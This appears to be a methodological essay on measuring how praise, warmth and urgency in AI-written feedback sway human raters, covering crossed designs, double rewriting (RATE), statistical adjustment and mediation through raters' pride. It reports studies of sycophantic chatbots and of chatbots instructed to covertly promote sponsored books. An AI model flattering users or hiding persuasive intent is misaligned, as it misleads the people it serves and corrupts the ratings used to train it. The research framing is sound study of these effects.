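A crossed design varies two things independently, so that every combination occurs. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026, includes an experiment that crossed the substance of a reply with its tone. Each of 804 participants imagined being the person at the centre of one of four disputes, also taken from the Reddit forum, and then read one of four replies. The reply said they were either in the right or in the wrong, and its tone was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like.

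Participants rated the quality of the reply from 1 to 7. The preprint of the study gives the full regression, from which the average for each kind of reply follows, relative to a critical reply in a neutral tone:

| | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Critical reply | 0 | +0.26 |
| Affirming reply | +0.64 | +0.48 |

In a neutral tone, telling participants they were right raised their ratings by 0.64 points (0.30 to 0.97). In a warm tone, it raised them by only 0.22 points. Tone had no significant main effect on rated quality. Among critical replies, warmth raised ratings by an estimated 0.26 points (−0.07 to 0.59), which is compatible with no effect and also with one nearly as large as that of affirmation. The affirmation effect appeared smaller in a warm tone, but that difference is also uncertain (−0.42 points, −0.90 to 0.05).

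The replies also show how hard it is to change tone alone. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to write warm versions with the same content and the tone of a close friend. In one scenario, a man announced his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house three weeks after his sister-in-law had a miscarriage. The neutral critical reply said such insensitivity probably helped explain why she was not close to the family. The warm version dropped that criticism, softened "a lack of consideration" to "a bit insensitive", and added that he would handle things better next time. Checkers with a list of items would have caught all three changes. If raters punish harsh criticism, the 0.26 points for warmth may be partly due to the reduced criticism.

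The substance of a reply can induce a state on its own, and removing the emotional wording does not remove that state. Participants who read an affirming reply in a neutral tone rated themselves 2.07 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who read a critical one. A warm tone made no significant difference to this. The experiment did not measure pride, which is different from believing that you are right, but good news about yourself is likely to be pleasant in any tone.

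In the grant proposal example, too, learning that the sample is too small may disappoint the researcher however the feedback is worded. Both versions contain that criticism, so its effect cancels when their scores are compared. Equal scores would be evidence that the praise made little difference, but they would not show that the output as a whole left the researcher's feelings, or the score, unaffected.

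Emotional content played a larger role in another experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which separated the facts that chatbots presented from the validation they offered. One-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the conversation. Enjoyment is closer to a rater state than certainty is, so substance and emotional content may both affect a verdict, but through different mechanisms.

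### Praise and urgency that carry information

Some praise is also an assessment. "Your aims are beautifully clear" may make a researcher proud, but it also lets them know that the aims don't need rewriting. Leaving it out of the stripped version would make the feedback less useful, and that version would deserve a lower score. A neutral replacement such as "the aims are specific enough to test" keeps the information. One test is whether the researcher would do anything differently after reading the praise. "You are an unusually original thinker" would change nothing in the proposal. "This proposal stands out in the field" is harder to classify, because it might encourage someone to apply to a more competitive funder.

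Vennemeyer and colleagues distinguish warranted from excessive praise, though for a different purpose. They count "Great job working through the problem!" as warranted for a user of low ability, who may need encouragement. Praising an engineer for simple arithmetic is excessive. A researcher testing whether undeserved praise raises ratings could remove only the excess. But deserved praise can also make people proud, so a researcher testing whether pride affects verdicts has to neutralize that praise too, while keeping the information it contains.

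Urgency can also be warranted. Suppose the feedback says, "Hurry! The submission window closes at five today, and you could lose everything if your department hasn't signed the form." The stripped version should cut "Hurry!" and "you could lose everything" but keep the deadline and the signature requirement, because they are substance and probably the most valuable part of the reply. A reader may still rush because the deadline is real, and rewriting can't remove that pressure without making the feedback worse. To measure the effect of that pressure, a researcher would have to vary the deadline itself, preferably with an imaginary proposal, since a false deadline could harm a real applicant.

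When it is unclear whether a phrase is substance or emotional content, the researcher can write two stripped versions, one that replaces the phrase with a neutral equivalent and one that omits it. If raters score both versions about the same, the classification matters little. If the scores differ, the result depends on how the phrase is classified, and the researcher should report both results.

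### When the stripped version feels cold

People may expect some courtesy in feedback, so a reply that goes straight to the faults can seem cold. If the version without praise annoys its readers, the difference in scores no longer measures only the effect of the praise. In the previous section, the original scored 66 and the version without praise scored 59. Praise might have raised the first score by 7 points, or coldness might have lowered the second by 7, and we can't tell which from the two averages.

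It can help to write a third version that is friendly but contains no praise. In the grant passage, it could open with "Thank you for sharing this proposal. The comments below concern the sample size, the budget and the aims." These two sentences have as many words as the opening they replace. If this version scores 63, then 3 of the 7 points come from the praise and the other 4 from being courteous rather than cold. If it scores 66, courtesy alone is enough to produce all 7 points.

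*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) is a precedent for using more than two levels. Its chatbots showed minimal, medium or maximal warmth combined with different levels of competence, and a separate group of participants interacted with chatbots that combined two kinds of empathy in a similar way. The results of Isley and colleagues also suggest that the choice of baseline matters, since consideration raised the score of a harsh reply much more than that of a polite one.

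A middle version may not be neutral, however. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply between the affirming and critical ones because people often took such replies as implicit approval. A researcher who reads "Thank you for sharing this proposal" may also hear some approval in it. No text is guaranteed to leave a reader's state unchanged, so researchers have to report which version served as the baseline for each result.

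### Choosing between a third version and a crossed design

Adding the third version takes fewer resources than the other remedy and suits feedback on real work. It requires one extra text and, with the same number of raters per version, 50% more raters. It separates the effect of praise from the effect of coldness, but all three versions contain the same criticisms, so comparing them cannot show how the criticisms affect the rater.

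A crossed design can show whether flattery raises the score more when it accompanies bad news, which neither a pair of versions nor a third version can reveal. In the grant example, it would have four replies, combining a favourable or critical assessment with a flattering or neutral tone. But the experimenter has to assign the assessment, and telling a researcher that an inadequate sample is fine could ruin a real application. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem in their crossed experiment by using imagined disputes. In another experiment, 800 people talked to a model about real conflicts of their own. The model either took their side or did not, and they learned afterwards that the experimenters had assigned its stance. Imagined cases are safer, but people may feel less pride or hurt about a proposal that isn't theirs.

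When only one of a favourable and a critical assessment is true, the two also differ in quality, and raters who score the accurate one higher may be right to do so. The crossed design therefore shows the effect of tone most clearly, by comparing flattering and neutral replies that share the same assessment. When the assessments themselves differ, the difference in ratings combines the effect of any feelings they induce with the effect of their merits.

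Researchers can combine the two remedies. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) crossed two levels of information detail with three levels of confidence, and every participant saw all six kinds of response. A grant study could likewise cross two assessments with three tones. But if each rater reads only one reply, as a study of induced states requires, each of the six versions gets a third as many raters as it would in a two-version study of the same size. Unless there are many raters, it is better to start with three versions of the real feedback and add a crossed experiment with imagined proposals if the criticisms themselves seem to be affecting the scores.

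## Correcting for unintended changes made by rewriting

Comparing an original with its stripped version measures the effect of emotional content only if the texts are otherwise the same. When a language model does the rewriting, they usually differ in other ways too. A rewriting error is any unintended change made by the rewriting, such as corrected grammar, a new sentence order or a more formal style. Checkers with a list of items can catch errors that alter the substance, but a rewrite can keep every item and still read better or worse than the original.

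### How rewriting errors bias the result

A language model writes the whole text again even when it is only asked to cut words, so any sentence can change. Narrow instructions only partly prevent this. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, models told to make minimal edits to student essays still used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that models asked to improve one part of an abstract often changed other sentences too. For *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), a reviewer read 24 rewrites that were each supposed to make one specific change, and found some other change in meaning in 20 of them.

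The effects of these errors on the score may not average out over many replies, because the errors can go in a similar direction. The models' revisions of the student essays all did so, whereas people's revisions were smaller and more varied. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase single-sentence scientific findings, and between 37.5% and 64% of each model's paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Across their rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. A rewrite of the grant feedback could similarly turn "the sample may be too small" into "the sample is too small", and researchers might score the firmer criticism differently.

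The study aims to estimate the total effect of the praise, which is the average difference in verdict between the original and a version that lacks only the praise. In the earlier example, the original scores 66 and the stripped version 59, so the total effect is 7 points. Suppose the model that writes the stripped version also smooths some clumsy sentences, which adds 2 points. The stripped rewrite then scores 61, and the naive difference is 66 − 61 = 5. This is 2 points below the total effect because only the rewrite has the smoother sentences.

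### Rewriting twice

In *RATE* (2025), Reber, Richardson and colleagues propose putting the same errors into both texts. The name stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, and the attribute is whatever property the researcher wants to study, here praise. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask a language model to rewrite the original without the attribute and to change nothing else. The result is the stripped rewrite.
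2. Ask the same model to put the attribute back into the stripped rewrite, again changing nothing else. The result is the restored rewrite.
3. Score both rewrites and subtract the stripped rewrite's score from the restored rewrite's.
4. Average these differences over many outputs.

As a formula, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ [R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))]

where y is an original output with the attribute, Re(y, 0) is its stripped rewrite, Re(Re(y, 0), 1) is the restored rewrite, R is the score and n is the number of outputs. For outputs that lack the attribute, the model adds it first and then removes it. The two estimates can differ, because adding praise to a plain reply may matter more or less than removing it from a flattering one.

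In the example, the restored rewrite has both the praise and the smoother sentences, so it scores 68. The corrected difference is 68 − 61 = 7, which is the right answer. The calculation no longer uses the original's score of 66.

This correction assumes that rewriting errors follow the same pattern whether the model is removing or restoring the attribute, and that they add the same amount to the score whether or not the attribute is present.

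Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a question with a known answer. They added typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. A review's first letter should not affect a reward model's score, so the true effect of starting with a vowel is about zero. They then asked GPT-4o to change whether each review began with a vowel, and it also corrected the typos. One review scored −7.6 originally and −5.6 after both the first and second rewrites. The naive difference, between the original and the first rewrite, is −2.0, all of it due to the typos. The corrected difference, between the two rewrites, is 0. As the researchers added more typos, the average naive estimate moved further below zero, while RATE's stayed close to zero.

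In a second test, they estimated how a review's length affected a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative. This effect should also be near zero. The estimate from a single rewrite was close to zero but drifted as they made length and positive sentiment more strongly correlated in the sample, while RATE's estimate remained stable. In a third test, on the effect of helpfulness, the true effect was unknown. RATE's estimate changed little when the researchers made the helpful responses in the sample more complex, while the estimate from simply comparing helpful and unhelpful responses changed a lot.

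### When the errors do not cancel

Typos are an easy case for RATE, because a model that has corrected them once has nothing left to correct the second time. Other errors may accumulate with each rewrite. The table shows what happens to the example if the second rewrite adds another 2 points:

| | No rewriting error | 2 points, once | 2 points per rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66 | 66 | 66 |
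| Stripped rewrite | 59 | 61 | 61 |
| Restored rewrite | 66 | 68 | 70 |
| Naive difference | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Corrected difference | 7 | 7 | 9 |

In the last column, the corrected difference is as far from 7 as the naive one, in the opposite direction.

When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase text repeatedly, the stated certainty of scientific findings changed mostly in the first rewrite. In radiology reports, the change accumulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. RATE needs only two rewrites, so it would accumulate less change than a chain of five. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which studied chains of translations, found that distortion could build up but that restrictive prompts and less random word choice reduced it.

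A researcher can check whether the error accumulates by stripping the restored rewrite again. This third rewrite should score 61, the same as the first, if the error occurs only once, and 65 if every rewrite adds 2 points.

That check compares two stripped texts, so it can't show whether removing praise causes different errors from restoring it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) gives some reason to expect a difference. It used a language model to grade ordinary rewrites from 1 to 10, and the average grade was 9.38 for adding an attribute but 7.97 for removing one. Removals might have scored lower because they changed other things or because they didn't fully remove the attribute.

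The second rewrite may also restore the attribute at the wrong strength. In the RATE experiments, one reply labeled as not positive called bouillabaisse a "great example" of seafood soup. The first rewrite made the reply more positive by calling it a "wonderful example", and the second, meant to reverse that change, called it "a disappointing example". The reward model scored the three texts 0.100, 0.102 and 0.051, so most of the corrected difference comes from a criticism that was not in the original. Similarly, a model told only to add praise might call the grant applicant a genius. The instruction for the second rewrite should describe the praise to restore, and separate readers should confirm that the original and the restored rewrite are about equally flattering.

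### Using the method with human raters

Reber and colleagues built RATE to study reward models, so using it with people extends the method. A reward model can score every version of a text without the first affecting how it scores the second, but people can't, so each version needs its own group of raters.

Human ratings may also violate the assumption that rewriting errors add the same amount with and without praise. Suppose smoother prose makes praise sound more sincere, so that the praise adds 9 points to a polished reply but only 7 to the original. RATE would then return 9, which is correct for polished replies but not for the one the AI system wrote.

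For this reason, having a third group score the original is useful, even though the formula doesn't use those scores. If the original and the restored rewrite get similar scores, rewriting probably made little difference overall. But detecting a small difference takes many raters. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a study needs about 1,570 raters per version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 points.

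In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) have already shown people pairs of texts made by double rewriting, to compare human preferences with those of AI models. For flattery, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and had GPT-4o answer them. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to agree more with the user, and rewrote the result to remove the agreeable language. Three people compared the two rewrites for each question, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

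People chose the flattering version about 50% of the time, and three language-model judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Reward models chose it somewhat less often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs.

These results don't rule out an effect of flattery on people, because the participants were reading replies to somebody else's opinion and the rewrites added agreement rather than praise. The participants also agreed with one another no more than they would have by chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 74.1%, counting a unanimous choice as 1 and a two-to-one split as 2/3, while three people choosing by coin toss would average 75%. The majority choices may therefore be mostly noise, which would explain much of the reward models' disagreement with them.

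### Adjusting for what else changed

Another approach is to measure how the versions differ and adjust for the differences statistically. This is simple for a known difference such as length. Isley and colleagues, for example, used a regression to compare replies of equal word count. It is harder when the researcher doesn't know what unintended changes the rewriting made. For these cases, recent methods use a representation of the whole text, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from it. Texts with similar wording and meaning have similar representations.

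Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, take the representation from inside the model that produces the text. An openly available model writes each text, or repeats an existing one word for word, while the researcher records its internal representation, V. People then rate randomly assigned texts. A neural network reduces V to a smaller set of features, f(V), that help predict the ratings beyond what the attribute itself predicts. The estimated effect is the average difference in rating between texts that have the same f(V) but differ in the attribute:

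Effect = E[E(Y | T = 1, f(V)) − E(Y | T = 0, f(V))]

Here E means an average, Y is the rating, and T is 1 for texts with the attribute and 0 for texts without it.

They applied this to 5,291 ratings of political candidates' biographies on a scale from 0 to 100. Mentioning military experience raised ratings by an estimated 4.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 8.6). Two older methods gave estimates of −4.3 and 45.7 points on the same data, so the choice of adjustment can change the estimate by more than the size of the effect.

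The method assumes that the attribute is separable from the text's other relevant features, meaning that a writer could change either without changing the other. Imai and Nakamura's method gave accurate estimates in simulations that met this assumption. When the attribute and the other features were overlapping topics, it and all the alternatives did poorly. One can easily imagine the same biography with and without military service, but praise is harder to separate from warmth.

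Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, steer a model while it writes by finding a feature in its internal activity that corresponds to a concept and strengthening it by varying amounts. Steering also changes other aspects of the text, so they adjust for a numerical representation of the text, after subtracting from each number the part that the strength of the steered feature predicts. In simulations with a true effect of 5, the resulting estimates had much smaller errors than those adjusted for the full representation.

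### Why a rich representation leaves nothing to compare

The subtraction is meant to solve a problem that affects all these methods. Adjustment compares replies with and without praise that are otherwise alike. But a representation detailed enough to capture clumsy sentences will also capture the praise, so replies with the same representation either all contain praise or all lack it, and the researcher has no comparable replies left.

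*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) shows a limit on how many comparable texts can remain. Let e be the lowest possible error rate when guessing from the representation whether a text has the attribute. Then at most a share e/α of the texts can have a probability between α and 1 − α of having the attribute. For example, if e is 1%, at most 10% of the texts can have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

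In the simulated documents, the full representation put an average of 99.98% of texts outside that range. Hiding the words that defined the attribute before computing the representation reduced this average to 1.7%. The true effect was 0.5, and hiding the words also reduced the bias in its estimate from 0.02 to about 0.01 with one standard adjustment method and from 0.09 to 0.01 with another.

Erasing everything in the representation that predicts the attribute removes too much. When Neubrander and colleagues tried a method that does this, the bias was 0.11, the same as with no adjustment. If replies with praise also tend to be more fluent, fluency helps predict which replies contain praise, so the method erases it even though the researcher needs to adjust for it. The subtraction that Feldman and colleagues use seems to have the same problem, because it removes any average difference in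 fluency between replies with and without praise. Their simulations could not reveal this problem because they generated the ratings from the representation that remained after subtraction.

Hiding words works best when a list of words defines the attribute. Praise often has no such list.

Adjustment also requires many different texts. If a study has only one original and one stripped version, every unintended difference between them occurs together with the difference in praise, and no statistical method can separate their effects on the rating.

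### Choosing a method

Hand editing is the best choice when the emotional content is in phrases that a person can delete or replace and there are few enough outputs to edit individually. In the grant passage, only the opening sentence has to change, and a text-comparison program can confirm that nothing else changed. A language model can still suggest the replacement, as long as it doesn't rewrite the rest. Preventing a 2-point error this way is much cheaper than recruiting enough raters to measure it.

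Double rewriting suits studies with too many outputs to edit by hand, or with outputs that have an emotional tone in every sentence. The researcher should report both the naive and the corrected difference. If the errors add the same amount with and without praise, and the second rewrite adds no more error than the first, the true effect lies between the two estimates or equals the corrected one. In the table's last column, that range is 5 to 9.

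Statistical adjustment is most useful when rewriting is impossible, as with ratings that a developer has already collected, or when a measurable difference such as length remains after editing. Adjusting for a text's whole representation makes sense only with many texts and an attribute that is clearly separable from everything else. Such an analysis should report how many texts have an estimated probability between 0.1 and 0.9 of containing the attribute. If hardly any do, the estimate depends on extrapolating to kinds of text that are missing from the data.

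## Measuring the rater's state after reading

Comparing an original with a good stripped version shows how much the praise raises the score. To find out whether the praise also makes researchers prouder, a study has to measure their pride. This is hard because asking people about a feeling can change it.

### Text, perception and state

Three kinds of measurement are easy to confuse:

- a property of the text: the reply contains praise
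- the rater's perception of the text: the reply seems empathic
- the rater's state: I feel proud

Anyone can check whether a reply contains praise, but only the rater can report how the reply seemed to them and how it made them feel. A rater may recognise flattery without feeling prouder, or feel proud without noticing the compliment that caused it.

O'Keefe (2003) argues in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks* that persuasion researchers should define a message by its content, not its effect on readers. If a "strong fear appeal" means a message that frightens people, then research on strong fear appeals can show that frightening messages persuade, but not how to write one. Likewise, if the grant study defined a flattering reply as one that makes researchers proud, it could not test whether praise causes pride.

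Experimenters often ask participants how they perceived a text and call the answer a manipulation check. O'Keefe points out that if two messages differ in length, they still differ even when participants don't notice. He also found that studies of guilt appeals commonly measured how guilty participants felt, but only to confirm that the messages had induced guilt. The studies did not report whether participants who felt guiltier were more persuaded, although they had the data.

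In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih had 1,208 employed adults recall a work incident that made them angry and discuss it with a chatbot, which some believed was a human expert. Among those who knew it was an AI, participants whose chatbot validated their emotions rated the conversation 0.37 points more successful at regulating their anger, on a seven-point scale. Li and Shih tested five mediators. Four of them (empathy, expertise, objectivity and support) measure how participants perceived the chatbot. The fifth, attachment to the chatbot, is closer to a measure of the participant's own state. Li and Shih also measured anger before and after the conversation, but they treated the change as a second outcome rather than a mediator, so the results do not show whether feeling calmer made participants rate the conversation more highly.

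Some of these perceptions are also close in meaning to the rating they are supposed to explain. Someone who says a conversation was emotionally supportive has nearly said that it helped with their anger. *Part 4*, an online tutorial on mediation analysis, warns that two such measures may be correlated because they share content, without either causing the other. When each perception was tested alone, support accounted for 136% of the effect of validation, empathy for 124%, expertise for 78% and attachment for 77%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they cannot be separate contributions. To limit this overlap in the grant study, the pride question should be about the researcher ("How proud do you feel?") and the score about the feedback.

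*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) uses properties of the text as mediators. Participants chose an e-book, often with help from a chatbot, and a random fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. When the chatbot had instructions to promote those books, 61.2% of participants chose one. When it also had instructions to hide its intent, 40.7% did. Salvi and colleagues measured eleven persuasive techniques in the chatbots' messages, such as adding caveats to descriptions of other books. Differences in these techniques accounted for 11.8 of the 20.5 points between the two groups, or 57%. They describe each technique as associated with participants' choices, because the chatbots adapted their techniques to each conversation.

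This analysis identifies wording that correlated with participants' choices, but not what participants felt. The caveats may have made the other books look worse, or made participants anxious about choosing badly. Even if text features explained the entire gap, feelings might also explain all of it, because any feelings would be a response to the wording.

### Choosing a state and a scale

The researcher should name the suspected state before collecting data. In *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, Kassam and Mendes (2013) asked participants about fourteen feelings, including pride, annoyance and shame. If praise affected none of fourteen feelings, there would still be a 51% chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level, assuming the answers were independent. The grant study can include a few other feelings, such as amusement and irritation, as long as it names pride as the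 main one in advance.

Three kinds of self-report scale are common:

| Scale | What the rater does | Weakness for measuring pride |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) | Rates 20 words, ten for positive feelings and ten for negative ones | "Proud" is only one of the ten positive words |
| Self-Assessment Manikin | Marks a cartoon figure in each of three rows, for pleasantness, arousal and feeling in control | Pride and amusement can look the same |
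| Short scale for one emotion | Rates a few similar words, such as "proud" and "accomplished" | Misses other feelings and hints at the study's purpose |

A general mood scale can miss a change in a specific emotion. If praise raises the answer to "proud" by 1 point and changes nothing else, the average of the ten positive PANAS words rises by only 0.1. Li and Shih's results are another example. Among participants who knew they were talking to an AI, validation reduced anger by 1.18 points and the neutral conversation reduced it by 0.92, a significant difference. On a ten-word version of the PANAS, the change in negative feelings did not differ significantly between the two groups. The anger question asked about the recalled incident, while the PANAS words included "nervous" and "afraid", which have less to do with that incident.

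A scale's reliability is the share of variation in its answers that comes from real differences between people rather than random error. Researchers often estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. Li and Shih report alphas of 0.80 to 0.85 for the short PANAS. Researchers cannot calculate alpha for Li and Shih's single anger question or for a row of the Manikin, because each yields only one answer.

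Adding similar items improves reliability. If one question has a reliability of 0.5, the average of k equally good questions has a reliability of

0.5k / (1 + 0.5(k − 1))

This gives 0.75 for three questions and 0.83 for five. But a high alpha does not show that a scale measures the right thing. The five questions in Li and Shih's expertise scale, which had an alpha of 0.98, were whether the chatbot was "expert", "experienced", "knowledgeable", "qualified" and "skilled", which are nearly the same question.

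Researchers should ask raters how they feel now. *How much Fear?*, a study of attitudes to wildlife, cites a review that found self-reports of emotion more likely to be valid when they concern current feelings. "How proud do you feel right now?" is better than "How proud did the feedback make you?", which requires raters to work out the source of their pride. Raters don't need to do that if they are randomly assigned to versions of the feedback, because researchers can compare the groups' answers.

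### Bodily and behavioural measures

Some measures don't require asking the rater anything. Skin conductance rises when arousal makes the rater sweat, but pride and anxiety can both cause arousal. Sensors on the face can detect activity in the muscles used for smiling and frowning, but a rater may smile because flattery is clumsy rather than because it pleased them. Reading time can show that the rater rushed. A long reading time is harder to interpret, because the rater may have been careful, confused or rereading a compliment they enjoyed.

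It can be hard to tell from behaviour which emotion a person is feeling. In a study by Kassam and Mendes, experimenters criticised participants' mental arithmetic in either an annoyed, incompetent manner, to provoke anger, or a warm one, to provoke shame. Two coders who did not know the conditions watched silent videos of the participants during a later task. They saw more anger and more shame in both groups than in a control group, but their ratings did not reliably separate the angry group from the ashamed one. Heart rate rose more in the angry group, though a faster heart rate would not by itself identify anger.

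Bodily measures also often disagree with what people report. *Multimodal prediction of trait emotional intelligence* cites studies that found no correlation between the two, and suggests that some people are unaware of their emotions or give answers they think are socially acceptable. The review *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli* says that neither bodily nor behavioural data are suitable for inferring what someone feels, but it recommends bodily measures for arousal, which people can misjudge in themselves. Skin conductance is therefore a reasonable choice when a reply is suspected of alarming its readers, while pride is hard to measure without a self-report.

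A continuous recording, however, can show whether a reaction began at the sentence of praise, before the researcher gave a score. It is also less likely than a questionnaire to interrupt the reading. In *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) point out that a questionnaire is a new event that may make participants wonder why the experimenter is asking, whereas they can stop noticing a recording that runs from start to finish.

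### Asking before or after the verdict

*Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers, says that the treatment should come before the mediator and the mediator before the outcome. That suggests asking the researcher about pride after they read the feedback and before they score it, although the question may change the score.

Asking about a feeling may make the researcher notice it and discount it. Hauser and colleagues describe an experiment in which sorrow lowered people's satisfaction with life, but not if they had first described their feelings. Describing them apparently led people to attribute the sorrow to its cause rather than to their lives in general. Pride induced by a compliment is harder to discount, as discussed earlier, but a question about it might help the researcher realise that it came from the compliment and not from the advice.

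Asking raters about their state can also create or strengthen an effect. Hauser and colleagues cite research on whether people make different judgments when a task feels easy than when it feels hard. Across several kinds of experiment, they did so only when they had first rated how easy the task was. Similarly, a researcher who has just rated their pride 8 out of 10 may feel prouder because they reported it.

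Kassam and Mendes tested the effect of asking people how they feel. They randomly assigned half their participants to report their feelings and the other half to answer questions about technology. Among angry participants, the amount of blood the heart pumped per minute rose only a fifth as much in those who reported their feelings as in those who did not. Reporting made no significant difference among ashamed participants. The angry groups were small, with 17 and 18 people, and those who reported did so both before and after the arithmetic task, so either questionnaire could have caused the difference. The study also measured a bodily response rather than a verdict.

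Asking about pride after the score doesn't affect the score, but it may distort the report of pride. The feeling may have faded by then, or the rater may infer it from the score: "I gave that feedback 85, so I must have felt good about it." Suppose pride has no effect on the score, and the praise raises the score by 7 points for other reasons. If each extra point on the score adds 0.1 to the pride people report afterwards, those who read the original will report 0.7 points more pride. Among people who read the same version, those who gave higher scores will also report more pride. The data will look as if the praise raised the score through pride, although the score actually raised the reported pride.

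In Li and Shih's study, participants rated the chatbot and the success of the conversation in the same exit survey. Participants who thought the conversation had succeeded may therefore have credited the chatbot with empathy.

### Testing whether the question changed the result

The remedy is to randomise the order and include a group that never gets the pride question. With two versions of the reply, this makes six groups. The table shows what would happen in the earlier example if asking about pride first led researchers to discount half the pride that the praise induced:

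| After reading, the researcher | Original | Stripped version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports pride, then gives a score | 63 | 59 | 4 |
| Gives a score, then reports pride | 66 | 59 | 7 |
| Answers neutral questions, then gives a score | 66 | 59 | 7 |

The neutral questions, like those about webcams, take as long as the pride questions, so any difference between the first and last rows comes from the subject of the questions, not the delay. If each researcher rates only one reply, those in the middle row don't know about the pride question when they score it. If they rate several, they will expect the pride question from the second reply onward, and only the last row will still show how people score replies when nobody asks about their feelings.

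*Survey Design, Order Effects, and Causal Mediation Analysis* (2021) used a replication to show that question order can change the conclusions about mediation even when the treatment's effect on the outcome is similar. In addition to comparing scores, the grant study should therefore check whether praise adds a similar amount of pride in the two groups that report pride, and whether pride tracks the score about as closely in both.

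These checks need many people. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a study needs about 1,400 researchers in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a gap of 7 points and a gap of 4. With 200 per group, the margin of error on that difference is about 5.5 points either way, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that the gaps are equal.

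Hauser and colleagues describe a dispute that arose from this problem. In a well-known experiment, people who held a pen between their teeth, which makes them smile, found cartoons funnier. A replication across many laboratories found no effect, but the researchers had filmed participants to check that they followed instructions. A later experiment found the effect only without a camera. The difference between the results with and without a camera did not reach conventional statistical significance, so researchers still disagree about whether the camera mattered.

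Few studies vary the order. Hauser and colleagues examined 614 articles in five psychology journals and found manipulation checks in 204 of them. In 180 of these, the check was verbal and always came at the same point. Hauser and colleagues prefer to test a treatment's effect on feelings in a separate pilot study. For the grant example, a pilot could show that the praise adds 2 points of pride without affecting anyone's score in the main study. But pride and scores would come from different people, so the pilot could not show how the two are related.

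Attention checks can have side effects too. Hauser and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had first passed a common trick question spent longer on later reasoning problems and answered them more reflectively. Raters who have just passed such a check may therefore read feedback more carefully than ordinary users do.

### Who has to do the reading

A hired rater who reads the reply on the applicant's behalf has little reason to feel proud. Suppose the praise raises the applicant's pride by 2 points and the hired rater's by 0.2. If each point of pride adds 3 points to the score, the indirect effect is 6 points for the applicant and 0.6 for the hired rater. A study of hired raters could therefore correctly find almost no effect through pride, but that result would not show how large the effect is for users.

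A study should recruit the people whose ratings the developer will use. If hired raters supply the training data, the study should recruit hired raters and show them prompts the way they normally see them. If the ratings come from users, participants need to submit their own work. Li and Shih did something similar by asking each participant to write at least 80 words about an incident of their own, which the chatbot then discussed.

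Other states depend less on who is reading. A graphic description of an accident could upset anyone, but a warning that the submission window is about to close will worry only someone with a proposal to submit. Asking hired raters to imagine that the proposal is theirs may help, but researchers need to measure whether they feel any pride in it.

### Carryover from one output to the next

A state can outlast the output that caused it. In Kassam and Mendes's experiment, the experimenter was speaking neutrally by the next task, but the heart rates of participants in the angry group were still about 15 beats a minute above rest, compared with 3 in the control group.

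In the grant example, suppose half the pride induced by one reply remains when the researcher rates the next. The effect on the results depends on the order of the replies:

- If each researcher reads both versions of one reply in random order, the flattering version raises the plain one's score by 3 points whenever it comes first. The plain version then averages 60.5 instead of 59, and the gap shrinks from 7 to 5.5.
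- If each researcher reads a long series of replies that are all flattering or all plain, pride builds up in the first group and the gap grows toward 13.
- If chance decides the version of each reply in the series separately, both versions follow a flattering reply equally often and the average gap stays at 7, with more variation in the scores.

Carryover can also work by contrast, as when a plain reply seems cold after a flattering one. The safest design gives each researcher only one reply. If that is too expensive, the experimenters should choose each version independently, record the preceding reply, and separately analyse the first reply each researcher reads, since nothing earlier in the study can have affected its rating.

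### What random error does to the estimate

Answers about pride contain some random error even with the right reader and the right timing. People misread the scale or hesitate between a 6 and a 7. In the example, the true indirect effect is 2 × 3 = 6 points and the true direct effect is 1 point, for a total of 7.

Suppose that among people who read the same version, the pride scale has a reliability of 0.7, and that nothing else influences both pride and the score. Random errors average out across a group, so the estimated difference in pride is still 2 points. The estimated effect of each point of pride does change. Some of the people who report high pride do so only by error, and their scores are no higher for it, so the slope falls to 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. The estimated indirect effect is then 2 × 2.1 = 4.2. The total effect is still 7, because it does not depend on the pride scale, so the other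 2.8 points appear to be direct:

| Reliability | Estimated indirect effect | Estimated direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

If pride is measured with a reliability of 0.7, it appears to explain 60% of the effect when it really explains 86%. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, a paper on genetic methods, also found in simulations that random error in the mediator makes standard analyses underestimate the indirect effect.

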